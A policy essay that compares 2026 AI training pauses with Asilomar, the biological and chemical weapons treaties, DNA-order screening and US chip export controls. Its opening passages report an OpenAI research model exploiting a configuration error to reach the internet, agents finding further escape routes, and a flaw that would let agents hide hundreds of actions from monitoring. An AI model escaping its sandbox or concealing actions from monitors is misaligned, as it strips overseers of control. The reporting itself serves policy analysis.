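On 12 September Dario Amodei called for a slower pace across the industry. Within nine hours the four biggest AI laboratories had endorsed the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). About a week later an OpenAI research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and set teams of agents to find other ways out, and they found several. OpenAI repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

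In November Amodei announced another pause at Anthropic, this time without a preceding incident. The company had delayed the main training phase of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend). UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller research projects continued, and that Anthropic said it would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January.

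| Who and when | What they stopped | For how long | Who could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists, July 1974 | Two kinds of experiment | Seven months | Other biologists, informally |
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models for release | Two weeks | No known outsider |
| Anthropic, summer 2026 | Riskier reinforcement learning and outside hacking tests | Several weeks | No known outsider |
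| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | No known outsider |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Main training phase of its next model | At least six weeks | Possibly METR |

In these pauses, the companies stopped particular kinds of training until they had improved their safeguards. None of the pauses was a compute cut-off, because the companies could use the idle chips for other work.

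### Who could check the AI pauses

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and access to its internal systems. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why such access matters. The attack on Hugging Face arose during development, so evaluators who tested only the finished model could not have caught it.

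The blog Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic is the only source for both the original training date and the delay. METR's staff could presumably see whether the run has started, but they can't easily establish when it would have started without the delay. The blog does offer some evidence that the delay is real, since Anthropic had mentioned it in an October filing to investors, where false statements carry legal risk. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about compute and training as examples of what the company can't publish. Outsiders would therefore depend on the evaluators for the figures needed to check a training cap.

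Evaluators with access to a company's systems may still be unable to confirm that it has fixed a flaw. METR and Redwood Research, another safety group, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its safeguards in use, but the two groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

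### Which conditions of 1975 are present

AI resembles biology in 1975 in that researchers themselves raised the alarm and a handful of organisations do the most advanced work. A few chief executives could therefore agree to a pause quickly. Past pauses have also been short, which made them easier to accept.

But the companies have no common rule for stopping or restarting. Each decides when its own safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI complains that it has to decide without knowing whether its rivals follow similar standards. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said the September pause had a "real competitive cost". Anthropic raised $81.3 billion by selling shares in November, 11 days before Amodei publicised the training delay. These companies risk losing customers and investors when they pause, whereas a biologist who waited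 seven months in 1974 risked losing credit for a discovery.

The evidence also differs between the two cases. The NIH relaxed its rules after experiments showed that the feared accidents were very unlikely. With AI, the feared accidents happened in 2026, and OpenAI resumed training because it had repaired the weaknesses it found. Those repairs were a reasonable ground for restarting, but they give less assurance about the next, more capable model.

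At the end of November, Anthropic and OpenAI made different proposals. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a complete pause as "infeasible and undesirable" but asks Congress for binding rules, including a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new model to build the next one. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself, with an exemption for safety work. OpenAI wants developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human intelligence, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the proposal sets no initial limit and leaves open who would check compliance and what would happen to violators.

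David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large firms can afford and small ones can't. This is a fair worry about the proposed law, but it explains the training delay less well, because the delay slows Anthropic without burdening its competitors. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that by early December there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

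Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. If he is right, pauses of a few weeks are useful mainly as practice. Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risks very small without stopping, but he too says only a law can ensure that every company complies.

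The NIH could enforce its rules without a law because it paid for the research. AI companies get their money from investors and customers, who have no common rules to enforce. Access to chips is the nearest equivalent to a grant, but the American government has so far denied it to foreign buyers rather than to American developers.

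## The Biological Weapons Convention and screening of DNA orders

The organisers of Asilomar kept biological weapons off the agenda. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which came into force a month after the conference, was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons, and it now has nearly 190 members. It has never had inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to write it, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme while a member.

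### A ban that depends on purpose

Members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire microbes or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes. They also renounce equipment for using such agents as weapons. The treaty does not list forbidden organisms or set permitted amounts. Whether a culture of anthrax bacteria is legal depends on whether it is meant for testing a vaccine or for spraying as a weapon, and the same fermenter could grow it for either purpose.

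This wording covers organisms that nobody had made in 1972, so governments have not had to amend the ban to keep up with science. But an inspector who found anthrax in a freezer would learn very little about whether it violated the ban without knowing what the owner planned to do with it.

Inspectors would also learn little from measuring how much of a pathogen a country holds. A bacterium that divides every half hour could have about 280 trillion (2^48) descendants after a day if its food lasted that long. A government can therefore keep a tiny, legal stock and grow more when it wants a weapon. Biology has no equivalent of the 8 kg of plutonium that nuclear inspectors use as their alarm level.

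### The Soviet programme

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compares five international agreements to find lessons for AI, and uses the BWC mainly as a warning. Its evidence is Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian Soviet organisation that worked on biological weapons from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. The organisation stockpiled anthrax bacteria and smallpox virus, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

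Western governments had suspected the Soviet programme for a decade before two insiders defected, Vladimir Pasechnik to Britain in 1989 and Ken Alibek to the United States in 1992, though Wasil and colleagues write that it came to light only with the defections. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. American officials suggested the next year that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, some American scientists found this plausible, and nobody could insist on visiting the site. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The size of the programme became clear only after the defections.

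A violation can also be very small. South Africa ratified the convention in 1975, and its apartheid government later ran a secret programme called Project Coast. Daily Maverick's *Peace-driven science rises from the ashes of apartheid-era bioterrorism* (2026) reports an estimate that the programme had about 20 scientists and 145 employees at its height, the size of an ordinary research institute.

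CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a report from the negotiations in Geneva, notes that biological weapons never spread as widely as many people had feared, and credits the convention with a major part in this. It's hard to say how large a part, because many armies also doubted that the weapons were useful, and President Nixon ended the American programme in 1969, before the treaty existed.

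### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of experts to study verification. A later group spent years drafting a protocol with compulsory declarations, visits to declared sites and investigations of suspicious ones. The United States rejected it in 2001, and the talks stopped.

Wasil and colleagues give two American objections to the protocol. One was that it was too weak, because a cheat could hide a great deal of work at sites that nobody had to declare. The other was that it was too intrusive, because inspectors might learn companies' secrets. These objections are compatible, since a drug company's most valuable secret may be the strain or process that an inspector would need to examine, while a weapons laboratory could be somewhere else. The superpowers had faced the same trade-off between transparency and security over their missiles,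 but missiles are easier to recognise than work on biological weapons.

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention have to report each year on subjects such as their biodefence programmes and vaccine plants, but many don't. Nobody checks the reports, and in 2024 the convention's support office had three full-time staff.

In 2022 the members put verification back on the agenda and set up a working group whose mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). The group decides by consensus. Iran and Russia have raised objections in recent sessions, and in August 2026 the United States questioned the words "legally-binding". Exporting and importing countries also disagree about how far governments may restrict sales of biological materials and equipment, according to *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the non-profit Nuclear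 Threat Initiative.

CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the draft report by the end of that session. They had five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, to settle the rest, and no paragraph counts until everyone accepts the whole document. The Italian ambassador, who had chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the process might implode. Much of the text on verification only sets out what later discussions might cover, so even full agreement in December would not start inspections.

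### How the chemical treaty differs

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, also bans weapons made with ordinary industrial technology, but it has inspectors, who work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which governments modelled on the IAEA. Like the BWC, it defines what it bans by purpose, so it forbids any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. It also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, with quantity thresholds.

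| List | Chemicals | Main limits for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Nerve agents, mustard gas and others with almost no peaceful use | One tonne in total per country, for research, medicine or protection |
| Schedule 2 | Toxic chemicals and weapon ingredients with modest commercial uses | Plants declare amounts above 1 kg to 1 tonne, depending on the chemical; inspections start at ten times that |
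| Schedule 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene for plastics | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes; inspections start at 200 tonnes |

Each government collects declarations from its plants and passes them on. Inspectors then compare the records with the equipment, walk through the plant and may test samples for listed chemicals that shouldn't be there. They can set their instruments to show only matches with a database of relevant chemicals, so a company's other products stay secret. Daley's "filterability" would require something similar for AI.

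A member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member country, at 12 hours' notice. The host can't refuse, and the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No government requested one in the treaty's first 25 years.

This was easier with chemical weapons than it would have been with biological ones. Chemicals don't multiply, so an army needs tonnes of them for use on a battlefield, and large plants to make them. Laboratories can identify a nerve agent or its ingredients from a sample. Politics also helped, because the Cold War was over, the United States and Russia wanted to get rid of ageing stocks, and chemical companies helped to design and test the inspections. The treaty also restricted trade in some listed chemicals with countries that did not join, which gave companies a reason to want their governments to join. American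 drug companies, by contrast, lobbied against routine visits under the biological protocol.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention have destroyed all the stockpiles they declared, more than 70,000 tonnes in total. Undeclared weapons have been the problem. Syria joined in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but its forces went on using chemical weapons. The OPCW suspended its voting rights in 2021, and Russia used its veto in the Security Council to protect Syria. The situation improved only after the Assad government fell. The British foreign ministry's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*, delivered in October 2026, welcomes the return of Syria's rights and the destruction that August of 42 munitions left from the old programme.

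Britain now calls Russia the gravest threat to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In its *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero accuses Russia of poisoning people with Novichok nerve agents in 2018 and 2020 and of using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops. Russia denies breaking the treaty. Using Novichok agents was already illegal in 2018 because the treaty's general ban covers every toxic chemical, but companies and governments did not have to declare them under its schedules until members added them in 2019.

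### Screening DNA orders

Biology does have one physical bottleneck, the companies that make DNA to order. Before they existed, someone who wanted the genes of a dangerous organism needed a sample of it, and laboratories guard those samples. *The Biorisk Question*, by the biotechnology company Asimov, explains that a file with the sequence is now enough, because a company will make the DNA and mail it. In 2002 scientists made poliovirus from synthetic DNA. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces voluntary screening of DNA orders to this event. By the mid-2000s suppliers had software to do it.

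Suppliers screen both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and staff investigate any match. Staff also check who the customer is and whether they have a good reason for the order, as vaccine researchers often do. If the answers are unsatisfactory, the supplier can refuse the order and tell the authorities. As under the BWC, the decision depends on purpose, but with screening someone has to assess that purpose before the DNA is shipped, and the process leaves a record.

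An industry consortium adopted a common protocol for its members, and the protocol closely follows voluntary guidance from the US health department. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that many companies want screening to be compulsory. This is understandable, because a company that screens carefully has costs that a careless rival avoids.

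American policy on screening DNA orders covers only buyers with federal grants. The White House science office's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) said that these scientists should buy only from suppliers that screened, but suppliers largely certified their own compliance. On 5 November 2026 the White House replaced it with a stricter policy, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the main changes. Suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with software tested by NIST, a federal standards agency. They also have to check who each customer is, report any flagged order and store their records for eight years or longer. A scientist who buys from a supplier that doesn't comply can lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation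 can count against the whole university.

DSIT's *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) is voluntary. The European Commission proposed compulsory checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act, which the European Parliament and the member governments must approve. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expects American rules to have some effect abroad even without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want to keep their American customers.

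Two gaps remain, and both have close parallels in AI. The first is that some suppliers fall outside the scheme. The American policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, so a company that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress would extend the duty to the whole market. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), an open letter from scientists and former officials, called for this in June. Sentinel Bio, a funder in this field, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, as its *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) explains. Meeting that goal would be real progress but could still leave almost a fifth of suppliers not doing both.

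The second gap is the benchtop synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Under the new policy, machines that federally funded scientists buy must block any job that approved screening software hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) reports a warning from Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University that the rule applies only to new machines. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but doesn't require it. A rule that put controls inside AI chips would have the same problem with the millions of chips already in use.

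DNA is easier to control than computing in one respect, because a DNA supplier can read exactly what the customer wants to make. A chip seller can check who the buyer is but can't see what the buyer will train on the chips.

### Enforcing a ban without a countable input

Outside the DNA trade, governments must rely on spies, insiders who talk, and the widespread feeling that germ weapons are disgraceful to enforce the BWC. This can work slowly. The Soviet program Biopreparat had tens of thousands of employees, and 16 years passed before a senior employee reached the West. AI researchers at private companies speak much more freely, as their open letters show, but a government could keep the staff of a secret project as quiet as the Soviet Union did.

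Iraq is a partial exception because inspectors there found something to count. In 1995 UN inspectors established that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, which is used to grow bacteria. This was far more than its hospitals needed, and about 17 tonnes were missing. Iraq admitted in July that it had made biological agents, and it disclosed the weapons after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. Even a rough accounting of materials was useful, though the inspectors had powers that Iraq had accepted only after losing a war.

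Wasil and colleagues conclude that verification is essential to an international agreement on AI. The contrast between the two treaties supports this conclusion, but less strongly than it seems to, because governments agreed to inspections in the treaty whose subject was easier to inspect. Syria's record also shows that a country can cheat under inspection. Still, inspectors made it much harder for Syria to deny what it had done, which no one could do to the Soviet Union after Sverdlovsk.

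### Is AI closer to chemistry or to biology?

Those who favour the Chemical Weapons Convention as a model for AI point first to the size of the largest training runs. A treaty could set tiers, as the convention's schedules do, and leave small users alone while requiring large data centres to make declarations and admit inspectors. The convention is also a counterexample to the claim that nobody can inspect a general-purpose technology. Phosgene, a chemical weapon in the First World War, is used to make plastics, and governments regulate it without banning plastics.

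Those who think AI is more like biology point out that people can copy a finished model as easily as they can grow bacteria. Having a copy, like having a culture of anthrax, doesn't prove what the owner intends to do with it, and the necessary equipment is getting cheaper in both fields.

Both arguments are right, but about different stages. Training a frontier model is an industrial process, like making nerve agents by the tonne, and inspectors could plausibly monitor it. Once the weights are circulating, control depends on how people use them, and governments are in roughly the same position as under the BWC. A training cap would therefore have to work before the model existed.

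The comparison with chemical weapons also makes AI look easier to regulate than it is in one respect. The chemical schedules list particular substances that a laboratory can test for, whereas a compute threshold does not identify a particular danger and governments would have to keep revising it. Wasil and colleagues describe how such revisions can go wrong in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods for export control. The group decides by consensus, and Russia has used its membership to block updates. Other members have responded by imposing their own controls outside the group.

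## US export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States acted outside the Wassenaar group and stopped the sale of its advanced chips to China. No other cut-off of computing power has come close to this scale. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the branch of the Commerce Department that licenses exports, has changed the rules every year since, sometimes to close gaps and sometimes to loosen them.

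### How the rules define a controlled chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the first version of the controls, restricted chips that were both fast at arithmetic and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes (GB) a second. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed but reduced the data rate to 400 GB a second. It sold the resulting H800 chip in China until the rules changed, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek said it had trained its V3 model on 2,048 of them.

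A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link speed and relied on arithmetic alone. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits in each number

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. It can perform twice as many on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same score. A data-centre chip needs an export licence if its TPP reaches 4,800. Some chips with lower scores also need one if they have high performance per square millimetre, because a buyer could otherwise wire together many small chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, which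 has a TPP of 2,368, just under a secondary threshold of 2,400.

TPP is a good measure of how fast a chip trains a model but a poor measure of how fast it runs a finished one. To produce each token, the chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and with a single user this takes longer than the arithmetic. The H20 reads 4,000 GB a second and the H100 reads 3,350. With a 70 GB model, the H20 can therefore produce up to 57 tokens a second and the H100 up to 48, although the H100 is nearly seven times as fast at arithmetic. The 2023 rule therefore restricted Chinese training runs much more than Chinese use of finished models. This weakness in the rule grew when developers began training models partly on long answers that the models generate, because training then also depended on how fast chips produce tokens.

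| Chip | TPP | Memory speed (GB a second) | American policy on sales to China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Needs a licence |
| Huawei 910C | About 12,000 | 3,200 | None (Chinese design) |
| Nvidia H200 | About 16,000 | 4,800 | Case by case |
| AMD MI325X | About 21,000 | 6,000 | Case by case |
| Nvidia B200 | About 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

### Machines, memory and foreign factories

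China could get around the limits on chip exports by making its own chips, so the United States also restricts exports of chip-making equipment. The 2022 rule covered some of these machines, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) revised the list. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to China. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, uses older machines that have to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips.

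In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security tightened the rules again with *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The law firm Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) lists new entries for machines and for high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory chips that sit beside an AI processor. The rule also covered more equipment made outside the United States. Memory may now constrain Chinese manufacturers as much as processors do.

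Foreign factories were another gap in the controls. American officials told the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that Huawei had obtained more than two million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC through an intermediary. Huawei's 910C AI chip contains two, so this was enough for about a million chips, and some of China's apparent success at making AI chips depended on silicon made in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) responded by adding checks for factories, which must presume that an advanced processor is a controlled AI chip unless there is good evidence that it isn't.

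### The reversals on the H20 and H200

The Trump administration halted sales of the H20 to China in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, 2025). Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In December, President Trump said Nvidia could also sell the H200, which has nearly seven times the H20's TPP, in exchange for a 25% fee to the American government (legal summary, JD Supra, 2026).

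The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. The bureau would consider each application on its merits if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) was below 21,000 and its memory speed below 6,500 GB a second, limits that AMD's MI325X narrowly meets. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay orders from American customers or divert factory capacity from them, and that shipments of the product to China won't exceed half of those to American users. The buyer must screen its own customers, including anyone who uses the chips remotely from abroad. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment.

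These terms mostly protect American customers, and none limits the size of the model a buyer trains. Under them, a Chinese company could now hope to get H200s for a data centre in China, but oddly, the Bureau of Industry and Security kept its presumption of denial for the same company's data centres abroad. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a bureau press release that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

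The House Foreign Affairs Committee used its legal powers to make the licensing records public on 19 November 2026, according to its announcement, *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). Companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and the government approved 879,000, according to Reuters' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Tencent was to receive 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. If someone could connect all 879,000 chips and run them at 40% of peak speed, the chips would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in just over three days.

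Few of the AI chips that the US approved for sale to China arrived. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) notes that suppliers had delivered none by May and very few by July. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to late October, and announced on 17 November, without explaining why, that it had stopped. At perhaps $25,000 to $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy between 80,000 and 100,000 H200s, or roughly a tenth of the number approved. Some of the resistance to the sales came from China. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, mentions David Sacks's complaint that China was "rejecting" the H200.

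### Four ways round a chip ban

A developer who can't buy chips openly can smuggle them, rent them, learn from someone else's model or copy its weights.

| Route | What the developer gets | Nuclear parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggling | Chips | Close: networks such as A.Q. Khan's moved centrifuge parts |
| Renting abroad | Computing time, and the weights it produces | Weak: countries pay foreign plants to enrich uranium, but the fuel then has to cross a border |
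| Distillation | Another model's answers, to train on | None: nobody can make plutonium by questioning a reactor |
| Copying weights | The finished model | Partial: bomb designs leak, but the thief still needs fissile material |

Smuggling is the hardest to measure. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in one cluster, they could complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about three weeks. The range is wide because analysts have to infer the number from court cases, traders' claims and advertisements.

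In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including its co-founder, with scheming to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. At about $40,000 per chip, including the server around it, $2.5 billion would buy about 60,000 chips. If the accusations, which are unproven, are true, a single network moved a quantity equal to a large fraction of the middle estimate for all smuggling in 2024. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling to China.

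Location checks are the main proposed remedy for chip smuggling. The usual method times a signal between a chip and a computer at a known place, since the delay limits how far away the chip can be. Nvidia built such a feature and confirmed in December 2025 that customers could use it, but Reuters reports that the company opposed the Chip Security Act, a bill to make location checks compulsory. Nvidia has since softened its position somewhat. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes a new requirement for some overseas cloud companies to use Nvidia's tool, which covers more than 100,000 chips. That is a small share of the millions Nvidia has sold, and smugglers are unlikely to use the tool voluntarily.

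Congress may make checks compulsory anyway. In October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that bought many Nvidia chips, to be a Chinese asset close to Huang. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the scandal pushed both parties towards stricter controls. By early December leaders in both houses had agreed to put three measures into the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* (Eastland), though none was yet law. The three are the Chip Security Act, the Match Act, which deals with chip-making machines, and the AI Overwatch Act. The original version of the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress 30 days to block certain export licences, according to *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb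 AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026).

### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could rent computing power abroad, which made much smuggling unnecessary. The October 2023 rule stopped exporters from sending chips to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but it wasn't clear that this covered a Malaysian data centre that sold computing time to a Chinese customer. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and took 18 months to replace it.

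The replacement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under American arms embargoes. They also need one for most shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because of the risk of smuggling. The bureau exempted the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

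"Significant" means a total TPP above 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an equivalent of about 750 H100s. At 40% of peak speed, 750 H100s perform about 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, slightly less than the European reporting threshold. They could train the 70-billion-parameter example in eight months, but a frontier model would need far more computing power. Chinese companies could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, though they couldn't easily combine them for a single training run.

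The rule may not survive a court challenge. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the bureau used to advise cloud companies that export rules didn't apply to selling computing power, since nothing was shipped to the user. The bureau had also asked Congress for the authority to regulate these sales, which makes it harder to argue that it already had it. It now maintains that much of this renting has been illegal since 2023.

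Nvidia has imposed its own rule that foreign cloud companies must earn at least 51% of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026).

### Learning from a rival's model

In *distillation*, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate the answers. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fake accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the claim, although it can see its own traffic better than anyone else.

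Distillation needs little compute. If each of those exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, and training the 70-billion-parameter example on them would take about 7 × 10^21 FLOP, roughly a thousandth of the main training run. But the developer still needs a fairly capable model to start from, which takes most of a training run to produce. Distillation mostly saves the developer the expensive experiments the leader ran to learn how to make a model reason well or write good software. Chip denial can't prevent distillation, so the leading companies have to catch it themselves by looking for suspicious accounts.

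Anyone who copies a model's weights can use the model without having to train it, and Chinese developers publish many of the best open-weight models. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, as Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) describes. The Bureau of Industry and Security removed that control in November 2026, along with most of the rest of the rule.

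Someone who copies a model's weights is still limited by how many chips they have. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs eight H200s just to fit in memory. A government or a well-funded criminal group can easily get that many, but a company that wants to serve 100 million people needs many more.

### How short of chips China is

Chinese production is small, and estimates of it vary. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported a few months later that Huawei planned to make 600,000 of the 910C alone in 2026, about twice the 2025 figure. By its specifications, the 910C has about three-quarters of an H100's TPP, and DeepSeek's engineers reportedly got about 60% of an H100's performance from it when running models. Chris McGuire, a former American official at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated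 in December 2025 that Huawei's total output had 5% of the computing power of Nvidia's. He expected this to fall to 2% in 2027 because Nvidia was growing faster.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data, found in May 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in large AI clusters and China about 15%. Its data covered only 10–20% of the world's total computing power in such clusters. It also counted clusters by location, so a data centre in Malaysia used mainly by Chinese customers did not count towards China's share.

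Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, gave Chinese companies at most a 20% chance of overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years. He said serving customers used most of his team's computing power, leaving little for research. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule on renting "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Executives who want the rules relaxed have a reason to exaggerate the harm, but they also have a reason to play it down, because their investors and government would prefer good news.

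### A gap of a few months

Despite the shortage, Chinese models are not far behind American ones. Epoch estimates that the best open-weight models of 2026, most of them Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed models, nearly all of which are American. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, finds a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks such as breaking into computer networks.

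Both figures compare models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any models American companies are using internally before release. They may also overstate the abilities of models trained by distillation, which can do well on familiar tests and worse on unfamiliar work.

Rapid progress helps explain why the gap is only a few months. Suppose that the compute in the largest training runs doubles every six months and that the compute needed for a given capability halves every year. The leader's effective computing power then grows eightfold a year, and a rival with a fifth as much, the ratio in Epoch's data, would be about nine months behind. The actual gap is shorter, perhaps because of rented chips and distillation, or because Chinese engineers use their chips more efficiently. Nuclear export controls, by contrast, could delay a country for decades because the technology it needed stayed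 largely the same.

### Do the controls work?

Those who think the controls work can point to the licence applications. Chinese companies asked for 3.4 million American chips in six months, at a 25% premium, and would be unlikely to have done so if Chinese chips were good enough. Udinmwen also reports a markup of $2.8 million on restricted hardware, presumably on a large system rather than a single chip. This scarcity raises the cost of every experiment and forces companies to choose between using chips for research and using them to serve customers. A lead of several months could also matter a great deal if AI systems soon do much of the work of building their successors.

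Supporters of the controls argue that smuggling is partly a sign that they work, since people don't pay smugglers for chips they can easily buy. They also argue that the controls have never had a fair test, because Washington left chip rental unrestricted for years, allowed sales of the H800 in 2023 and approved sales of the H200 in 2026.

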